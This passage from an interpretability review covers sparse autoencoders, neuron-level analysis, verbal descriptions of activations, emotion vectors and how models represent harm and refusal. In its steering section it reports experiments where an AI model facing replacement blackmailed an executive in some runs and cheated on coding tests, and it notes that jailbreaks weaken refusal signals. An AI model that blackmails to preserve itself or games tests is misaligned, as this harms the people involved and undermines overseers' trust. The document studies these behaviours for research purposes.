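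Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. Training assigns each feature in the higher layers of the tree to a parent, and the feature can fire only when its parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ fires on } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each layer of the tree, together with the layers before it, must also reconstruct the input. A grief feature whose parent is the distress feature can't absorb it, because the grief feature is inactive whenever the distress feature is. But training might assign the grief feature to another parent, such as family life, and then it could still activate in place of the distress feature in some cases.

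Researchers had usually identified parents by co-firing, counting a feature as a parent if it was active nearly every time the child was. Cao and colleagues show that this test is not enough. One feature in their dictionaries fired on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it qualified as the parent of most of the narrow features they could interpret. Another fired mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it qualified as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired weakly on those words. In the same way, a researcher could wrongly identify a feature for first-person storytelling as the common parent of features for grief, fear and shame.

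They therefore add a second condition, which uses a probe to estimate the true direction $d_c^*$ of the child's concept. The score is the smaller of two cosines, one for the child's direction $d_c$ and one for the parent's direction $d_p$:

$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

If the true direction of grief is an equal mixture of distress and a component specific to grief, the faithful code in the distress example scores 0.71 and an unrelated parent scores 0. The absorbed code also scores 0.71, because its distress feature still points in the right direction. Testing for co-firing reveals the absorption, because the absorbed parent never fires with its child. A researcher therefore needs both conditions to recognise a working hierarchy.

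With an average of 80 active features, a four-layer Tree SAE did at least as well as a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on absorption, splitting and reconstruction. It also found far more genuine parent-child pairs. However, training is more complicated because it must periodically move features that haven't fired for ten million tokens to more active parents. A tree also allows each feature only one parent, so "grieving soldier" must go under either grief or soldiers.

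Martin-Linares and Ling's own method, attribution-guided distillation, selects features by how much they matter to the model's predictions. After training a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they scored the features in its smallest nested set by

$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\left(\left|a_j \,(g \cdot \hat{w}_j)\right|\right)$$

where $a_j$ is the feature's strength on a token, $\hat{w}_j$ is its direction, and *g* measures how the model's prediction error responds to small changes in the activations. $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over a sample of tokens. They kept the smallest group of features that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze the encoder directions of that group, and trained everything else again from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 features out of about 65,000 had survived the last two selections.

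New dictionaries built around this core improved on several SAEBench scores. In the main version, the core features are also exempt from the limit on active features, so silencing one doesn't make room for another. This removes one of the pressures toward absorption. The method needs seven extra training runs. Its score also keeps rare features out of the core, because a feature that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens has a 99th percentile of zero. A distress feature could easily be that rare in ordinary text, so we could conclude little from its absence among the 197 core features.

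### The case for neurons

All these designs learn a new list of directions, which may not be the units the model computes with. The model already has neurons, which are grouped in each layer into a block called an MLP. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running activations that pass from layer to layer. If neurons are the real units, the way an SAE divides distress into features matters much less.

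By 2023, the field had mostly stopped using neurons as units of analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that SAE features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions from other methods. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components.

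Opinion began to shift in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace the steps behind a model's outputs. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped produce some of the best-known evidence of this mixing.

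In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Roughly another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation is included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to voyages in general and to steam engines.

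His work on image models bears more directly on splitting. He trained versions of one classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions replaced with neurons for specific cars. He used no autoencoder, so the network itself had made the finer division. A larger language model might likewise replace a distress neuron with separate neurons for grief, fear and shame.

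Even then, the model could still have a single concept of distress. Each of the three neurons adds its own vector to the residual stream, and all three vectors might contain the same distress direction, which later layers could use whichever neuron added it. Counting neurons therefore has the same weakness as counting dictionary features. A researcher would have to compare the neurons' output vectors with a probe for distress, then switch the neurons off to see what changes.

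Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It reports three kinds of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons.

- **Sparsity:** setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
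- **Number of roles:** most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, judged by what drove the neuron and what later parts of the model did with its output.
- **Prediction:** using a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages on which it fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

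Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responded to hospital vocabulary but was described as "physical suffering", the judge would still do well, because few random passages mention hospitals. Passages about a hospital's budget, or about pain at home, would be a harder test.

The sparsity result also looks less striking across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also notes that Goodfire left out a block of neurons that is always active. With that block included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 8%. Individual neurons may well be interpretable, but a model that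 needs hundreds of thousands of them on every token could still spread its representation of distress across many neurons.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that an explanation is most valuable in unfamiliar situations. They propose repeating the tests on nonsense text, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks would be especially useful for studying an AI's concern for people.

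### What neurons write

Also in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) addressed three older objections: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Both were at Anthropic, Shone through its Fellows Program. Their main approach was to examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire.

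One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its output adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were distributed, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

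The J-lens, which was used to read the outputs, estimates the concepts a direction stands for from its average effect on later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions add a lot of noise to that average, and built a version that mostly discards those positions. Because of this noise, some of the readings for individual neurons may be wrong.

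The "John" neuron also shows that a shared output is not enough for a unified concept, since the tool and the evangelist have only a name in common. Judged by output alone, a neuron that adds "pain" for a broken leg, a tedious form and bread (*pain* in French) would look unified.

In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they output, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Using them to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. So some neurons carry usable information about harm, although classifiers trained on labels can find information that the chosen neurons do not capture.

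Neurons may be better suited to analyzing MLP layers, and dictionaries to analyzing the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model at close to full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream, where dimensions are limited, but not in its MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the residual stream does contain superposed features for SAEs to separate, even though the neurons that write to it don't. The distress direction would then exist in the residual stream however many neurons contributed to it.

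### Describing activations in words

A third approach does without a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for a close match between the original vector *h* and the rebuilt one. Its quality measure is the fraction of variance explained:

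$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Preliminary training on text summaries gave a value of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them cost little accuracy, so the information seems to be in their meaning rather than in a hidden code.

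An SAE has to describe every activation as a sum of features from its dictionary, whereas the verbalizer can write "grief", "distress" or both. The verbalizer is a useful contrast because it has no fixed list of features, so splitting and absorption can't occur as they do in an SAE. The researchers found strong agreement between its descriptions and SAE features, although the descriptions were often more specific.

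When the verbalizer uses the same word for two activations, that is still poor evidence that they share a component. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it can already classify grief and shame as forms of distress. It could write "distress" for both even if their activations had nothing in common. Different words would not show that the model represents distress in separate parts either, because English has many words for closely related feelings.

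The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. "Someone is distressed" is a broad theme, so it may be among the more reliable things to look for. If the descriptions don't mention distress, it might still be represented in the 20 to 40% of variance they fail to capture. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase.

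Editing the descriptions gives a better test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and edited the mentions of its habits and carrots as well. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

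A researcher could apply the same method to distress by rewriting descriptions of a grieving person so that the person is calm. If the resulting direction also changed how the model responds to frightened or ashamed people, then grief, fear and shame would share a component that has the same causal role in each. Comparing the separate directions for grief, fear and shame would give weaker evidence, because the reconstructor might produce similar vectors just because the edits were similar.

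### Two teams turn away from full decomposition

Two of the research groups that did most to develop SAEs no longer aim mainly for a complete list of a model's parts. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them, but they didn't rule out that it could work with more time and investment.

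Their reasoning came partly from their own work on SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and concluded that they would have learned more from tasks with a measurable result. In one such task, which bears on unity, they expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to perform better than other classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Martin-Linares and Ling similarly report that simple probes on the raw activations often match or beat SAE features when labels are available. A probe is therefore the better starting point for a researcher who has labelled passages about distress, while an SAE is more useful for discovering things nobody thought to label.

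Anthropic's team followed a year later, shifting from decomposing whole networks towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Lindsey gives three reasons. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from their outputs. Several incidents of unwanted behaviour created a need to know what a model was representing when it acted. The team also wants to understand better how the effects of training generalize. These reasons concern urgency and usefulness, and don't settle whether a model has a single correct set of parts.

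## Emotions

Researchers have studied emotions more closely than any other concept that bears on welfare, using both dictionaries and directions averaged from labelled stories. A dictionary has dozens or thousands of features for a single emotion, depending on how one counts, while averaging gives one direction for each emotion word.

### Features for 26 emotions in two languages

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, looked for the features of 26 emotions in English and Chinese. They used public SAEs for two open models, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. For each emotion, they started with words that people associate with it, kept the ten whose features most resembled those of the emotion's name, and collected every feature that fired on any of the ten.

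The table gives the English results for a narrower and a wider dictionary at each depth. The last column, calculated from the counts, shows how many of the 26 emotions a feature belonged to on average.

| Model and depth | Features per emotion, narrower → wider | Emotions per feature, narrower → wider |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, quarter | 1,277 → 1,776 | 4.0 → 2.7 |
| Gemma, half | 1,269 → 2,113 | 7.2 → 5.8 |
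| Gemma, three quarters | 246 → 235 | 2.6 → 2.2 |
| Llama, quarter | 2,518 → 1,868 | 6.2 → 3.7 |
| Llama, half | 1,185 → 1,119 | 4.0 → 2.8 |
| Llama, three quarters | 428 → 457 | 2.9 → 2.3 |

The narrower dictionaries had about 16,000 features for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama. The wider ones had about 131,000, although the paper's table of counts labels the wider Gemma dictionaries 32k.

Most of these features are probably not about emotion. A feature for the letters "joy", or for adjectives, would count towards joy if it fired on "joyful". The count is also limited, however wide the dictionary is, because ten words can activate at most ten times as many features as one word. So it isn't surprising that a much wider dictionary sometimes gave more features per emotion and sometimes fewer.

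Width had a more consistent effect on sharing. The average feature belonged to fewer emotions in the wider dictionary in all six comparisons, and in all six for Chinese. English and Chinese also shared less. A quarter of the way through Gemma's layers, about 38% of an emotion's English features also fired on the Chinese words in the narrower dictionary, compared with 25% in the wider one. Both changes look like splitting in the dictionaries, so they aren't evidence that the model separates the emotions or the languages.

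Wu and colleagues used the features that the two languages shared to predict people's ratings of thousands of words for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is) and arousal (how calm or agitated). These features predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. But each predictor could combine thousands of features in complicated ways, so its success doesn't show that any one component is common to all unpleasant words.

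For steering, the researchers kept only the features in each list that contributed most, such as 45 of the 986 for fear in Gemma. They tuned the number of features separately for each model. Across six basic emotions, they used about 40 features per emotion in Gemma's narrower dictionary and about four in Llama's wider one. Stronger steering made sentences about neutral words read more like the target emotion. The results were less precise for subtler emotions. In one Chinese example, steering an answer about winning a Nobel Prize towards confusion produced a speech about loneliness and pain.

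### Features that change the model's answer

Measuring a feature's effect on the model's answer is a stricter test than checking whether the feature fires. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, gave seven open models 9,870 short texts by people who had named their own emotion, and asked the models to choose among six emotions. They ablated each feature that was especially active on one emotion and measured the change in the logit for that emotion's name. They set aside features that affected all six emotions about equally, then kept the smallest group whose combined effect was close to the maximum.

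| Emotion | Average number of features | Average effect of one feature on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 |
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 |

These numbers are totals over all of a model's layers, with about three features per emotion in each layer. Many of these features may be successive stages of one process, so the 34 features for fear are not 34 kinds of fear. When the researchers ablated fear features in one layer but restored those in the next layer that had any, they recovered between 73% and 105% of the lost effect.

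The counts also depend on the dictionary's sparsity. Shu and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 16,000 features each for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. They found 20 fear features in the sparser dictionary, which has fewer features active at once, and 103 in the other. Of the six emotions, fear had the fewest features and the strongest average effect in the sparser dictionary, but the weakest average effect in the other. For the base version of the model, the two dictionaries had 22 and 58 fear features, with average effects of 1.10 and 0.42. Multiplying the number of features by their average effect gives about 24 in both cases, as if the same total effect had been divided among different numbers of features. The products match less closely in the instruction-tuned version.

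The study leaves the effect of dictionary width largely untested. Similar trends appeared at 16,000 and 32,000 features, but the wider dictionary was for Llama and the narrower ones were for Gemma, so the model changed along with the width. The study did not include much wider dictionaries.

How concentrated an emotion's features are doesn't by itself determine how well a model recognises that emotion. Disgust, whose features are scattered, had an average F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness. But surprise scored only 0.32, even though its features were few and strong. Shu and colleagues attribute this to surprise features firing alongside stronger features for other emotions, particularly joy.

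Disgust overlapped with anger. Of the features that belonged to either emotion, 12% on average belonged to both, the highest figure for any pair. When the researchers copied the activity of disgust features into a text about another emotion, the model's answer often changed to anger. Some of this overlap may be accurate, because an event that disgusts someone may also anger them, and each text had only one label.

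Some evidence suggested that emotions divide into narrower kinds. In some models, disgust at spoiled food or someone eating live worms formed one group, and disgust at cruelty or obscenity formed another. Joy sometimes separated into joy about shared experiences and joy about achievements. Sadness divided less neatly because most of its groups shared a theme of loss. The clustering method always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so the overlap for sadness is more informative than the fact that joy had two groups.

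Finding mostly separate features for the six emotions is weak evidence that they have no common part, because the procedure removed features with similar effects on all six. It might have removed a feature for distress in general.

### How to make 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues did not use a dictionary. They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, on 100 topics such as a delayed flight or a rejected manuscript. They then ran the stories through the same model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar{h}_k$ is the average for emotion *k*, its vector is

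$$v_k = \bar{h}_k - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar{h}_j$$

They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral dialogues, enough to account for half the variance, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties of the text. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Because this formula subtracts the overall average, the vectors can show how emotions differ from one another, but not whether they share a component for emotion in general. Suppose each average is $s + e_k$, as in the simple model, where *s* is the part that all emotions share. The overall average also contains *s*, so the subtraction removes *s* from every vector.

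Subtracting the mean changes a component that only some emotions share, but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model adds a component *u* for every unpleasant emotion and nothing for the others, and 60% of the emotion words name unpleasant emotions. After the subtraction, unpleasant emotions have 0.4*u* and pleasant ones have −0.6*u*. Joy and sadness then seem to point in opposite directions along *u*, although the model added *u* only for the unpleasant emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness, but this result alone can't distinguish a scale from pleasant to unpleasant from a component for unpleasantness.

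### Valence and arousal

In a principal component analysis of the 171 vectors, the first component explained 26% of the variance and the second explained 15%. The first component placed fear and panic at one end and joy and optimism at the other. The second separated serene and reflective states from anger and playfulness. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

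If the 171 vectors had equal lengths and were otherwise unrelated, each component would account for about 0.6% of the variance. The first component accounts for more than forty times that, so the emotion vectors share a good deal. Still, 59% of the variance lies outside the first two components. If the vectors had equal lengths, a typical emotion vector would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the valence component, so much of it could represent other differences, such as those between grief and terror.

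When the researchers divided the vectors into ten clusters, "distressed" fell into one with "afraid" and "panicked". "Grief-stricken", "lonely" and "ashamed" fell into another. The four kinds of distress in the earlier example would therefore belong to two clusters, both on the unpleasant side, though the researchers chose the number of clusters.

The valence result has replicated well in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations with valence of 0.83 and 0.76 in two smaller open models. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also finds valence mainly on the first component, with a correlation of up to 0.89, while arousal is spread over several others. Its valence scores came from the models' own ratings of emotion words, so the correlation measures consistency within each model, not agreement with people. The emotions formed a rough circle in the plane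 of valence and arousal, which an SAE may represent with many features, each covering part of the circle.

The evidence for arousal is weaker. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories and repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-27B, a model without assistant training. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so he did not count it as a replication. He also found much of the geometry, but not arousal, in the model's static token embeddings, which do not depend on context.

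Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that a simple embedding model might reveal similar structure, and they treated the geometry mainly as a check that their vectors made sense. The stronger evidence for an abstract concept of an emotion comes from cases where the words barely change.

### The Tylenol test

In one such case, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two versions of the message that differ by one digit, giving the dose as 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg. In early layers, the "terrified" vector was not clearly more active for either dose. In later layers, it was more active for the dangerous dose, most clearly just before the model's reply.

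Static word vectors can't explain this, because "8" is no more frightening than "1" without the rest of the sentence. The model has to combine the number with the name of the drug. At least in this case, that answers the objection in *World Properties without World Models* that vocabulary alone might identify the emotions.

The vector was learned from stories about terrified people, but here it responded to danger that a cheerful user hadn't noticed, so it wasn't tracking what the user felt. The researchers interpret its activity during the user's message as an assessment of the situation. Later activity may partly reflect an alarmed reply that the model was preparing.

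Other tests also held the vocabulary nearly constant. When a message described someone as *not* feeling an emotion, the emotion's vector was active in early layers but dropped almost to zero by the late ones. Another test described a couple planning an anniversary party and varied whether their marriage had been going well or badly. The difference persisted in late layers, even on the identical words about friends and live music.

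### Steering preferences and behaviour

To find out whether the model uses these vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured its preferences. They offered it all 4,032 ordered pairs from a list of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (correlation 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

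They then added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores follow the usual chess rating scale, a 212-point increase would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85), which was strongly related to the emotion's valence (0.76). This is some of the best evidence that emotions share a component with a common causal role.

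However, the steering in this experiment was very strong, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation vector. When the researchers asked the model to describe the activities under "blissful" steering, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, the strength used to measure preferences, the description no longer mentioned fraud. So the model may have preferred some steered activities partly because the steering stopped it from representing them accurately.

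Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, while the correlation with preference was about the same at every depth. So an emotion vector can predict a choice even in layers where adding it barely changes that choice.

Experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional company and learned that another AI would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks that the model could solve only by cheating, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 along "desperate" to about 70% at +0.1.

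The "desperate" vector came from stories about people, such as a freelancer who can't pay the rent. Vocabulary seems unlikely to connect those stories with failing software tests. In one programming example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

Valence can't explain the blackmail result, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced the blackmail rate. Something about "desperate" other than its unpleasantness must matter. The model seems to use a broad component like valence for some choices and more specific components for others, as a person might dislike both grief and boredom but act differently on them.

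The relation between emotions also depended on whose feelings the text described. After the words "He feels", steering towards one emotion made the others less likely as the next word. After "I feel", with the model speaking as the assistant, steering towards "desperate" also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely.

Any large push on a model's activations may change its behaviour, so steering experiments need a comparison with random directions. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a useful design that scales valence vectors to each model's activations, applies them in both directions at equal strength, and includes random vectors at right angles to one another. In the blackmail test, "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, which already makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

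### The speaker's emotion and the other person's

The clearest division is by who has the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then made separate vectors for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

The vectors for the human's fear on the human's turn and the assistant's fear on the assistant's turn were very similar. So were the vectors for the assistant's fear on the human's turn and the human's fear on the assistant's turn. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

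Each set nevertheless had much the same internal geometry. A small example shows how both can be true:

| | Present speaker | Other speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Grief | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The cosine between fear and grief is 0.6 in both columns, but any vector in one column has a cosine of 0 with any vector in the other. A probe for the present speaker's fear would therefore not detect the other speaker's fear, even though the model arranges the emotions the same way for both.

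This division is useful because the model may need to represent both the user's panic and the assistant's calm while the assistant is speaking, and a single set of directions would mix them up. The model uses the same two sets of emotion vectors for everyone, divided by role rather than by individual, so its representations are much less fragmented than they would be with a separate set for every character.

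The two sets also affect behaviour differently. After the greeting "Hi, Claude", steering towards the present speaker's fear made the model write as if it were frightened and needed help. Steering towards the other speaker's fear made it offer reassurance, and steering towards the other speaker's anger made it apologise. The vector for the other speaker's anger was most similar to the present speaker's "sorry" and "guilty" vectors, with cosine similarities of about 0.35. The "other speaker" vectors may therefore represent both the other speaker's emotion and a typical reaction to it. The effects were clear for only some of the emotions. Claude also wrote the dialogues itself, so the vectors may have been influenced by what it treats as a normal reaction.

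### Hidden and lasting emotions

People often conceal what they feel. In one of the dialogues that Sofroniew and colleagues generated, Cameron has just missed a promotion that was supposed to help with medical bills. He is desperate, but tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. For each of 15 emotions, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many such dialogues, hoping to find a representation of the character's inner state.

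The "deflection" vectors seemed to represent the concealment of emotions. The one for anger was active when people said they weren't angry in situations where they might well be. Steering towards hidden sadness made a bereaved character insist that he was fine. These vectors had very low cosines with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions, and about 80% of their length lay outside the space of the ordinary vectors. However, the deflection vectors for unpleasant emotions still promoted words for the hidden emotion, so the separate directions have related effects on the output. A monitor that used only the ordinary "sad" vector might miss someone who was hiding their grief.

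The researchers also tried to find a signal for a character's emotion that stays active throughout a conversation, even while the character talks about something else. They trained a classifier on five kinds of dialogue, including ones where the emotion was hidden or irrelevant to the topic. On new examples of the same kinds, it identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, though, it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

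Despite the failure, the model can still retrieve how a character feels. In sentences such as "Person A is calm but Person B is afraid", a later reference to either person reactivated the matching emotion in later layers. A language model can look back at earlier tokens, so an emotion may not have to stay active all the time. Sofroniew and colleagues also allow that a lasting state might exist in a form their linear methods can't detect.

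### What an average can establish

Averaging labelled stories gives a direction for any word on the list, whether or not the model treats that word as a unit. To see why, pool the stories for "sad" and "sleepy" under an invented emotion, "slad". With equal numbers of stories, its vector is exactly

$$v_{slad} = \frac{v_{sad} + v_{sleepy}}{2}$$

A vector for "sladness", an invented blend of sadness and sleepiness, would respond to both sad and sleepy characters, and steering with it would probably make the model's text sadder and sleepier. This would not show that the model has a concept of sladness. For the same reason, finding 171 vectors is not evidence that the model represents emotions in 171 units.

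Checking which passages activate a vector most is not reliable either. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the vectors in his replication peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. Sofroniew and colleagues did rule out one simple confound. When they steered the model and asked "What just happened?", it didn't describe events from the stories.

Transfer and steering have to provide what the average can't. The next table applies the five senses of unity to a single emotion and to unpleasant emotion in general.

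| Sense of unity | One emotion, such as fear | Unpleasant emotion in general |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | No, the dictionaries use several | Unknown, because the main study set aside features with similar effects on all emotions |
| One direction | Yes for the present speaker's expressed emotion, but other speakers' and hidden emotions have different directions | Partly, through the valence component |
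| Shared geometry | Yes, including across speakers | Yes |
| Common causal role | Yes, in tests as different as blackmail and programming | Probably for preferences, but not for blackmail |
| Transfer to new cases | Yes, from stories to situations like the Tylenol message | Not tested on emotions left out of training |

The last cell matters most for a concept like distress. A researcher could fill it by running the transfer test with messages like the Tylenol one, which differ by only a word or a digit. In a steering experiment, the researcher could then remove the valence component from the "hostile" vector before adding it to the activations, much as Chanin and colleagues removed the letter S from "short". If the "hostile" vector no longer made activities less attractive, the vector's effect on preferences would come from the part it shares with other unpleasant emotions.

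## Harm and welfare

Feelings are only part of welfare. A woman who has lost her savings to a fraudster is worse off even if she hasn't noticed yet and feels fine. Most interpretability research on welfare beyond feelings is about harm, and it often treats four different things as one. A harmful request is a request for help with something that could hurt people. Harm to someone is an event that leaves that person worse off. Refusal is when the model declines to help. Low welfare is when a person is doing badly, which can happen even if nobody has done anything wrong.

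| Message | Harmful request | Harm to someone | Likely refusal | Someone doing badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I empty my aunt's bank account?" | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Unknown |
| "My cousin emptied my aunt's bank account." | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| "My aunt has been lonely since she retired." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | No | No | Sometimes | No |

A probe trained to separate messages like the first one from ordinary requests might detect the user's intention, the threat to the aunt, or the refusal that the model is about to write, because the training labels fit all three equally well.

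### Harmfulness and refusal

Earlier research had found that ablating a single direction stops a model from refusing, and many researchers assumed that this direction represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by reading the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

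The informative cases were the model's mistakes, when it accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless instructions that it accepted. Harmless instructions that it refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness first and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

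Zhao and colleagues took one direction from each position. In Llama 2, an older model from Meta, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. The researchers therefore reversed the usual link between harm and refusal. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. When the user wanted to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

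There is good evidence that a model's representation of harmfulness has a causal role separate from refusal. Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal much, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how it represented their harmfulness.

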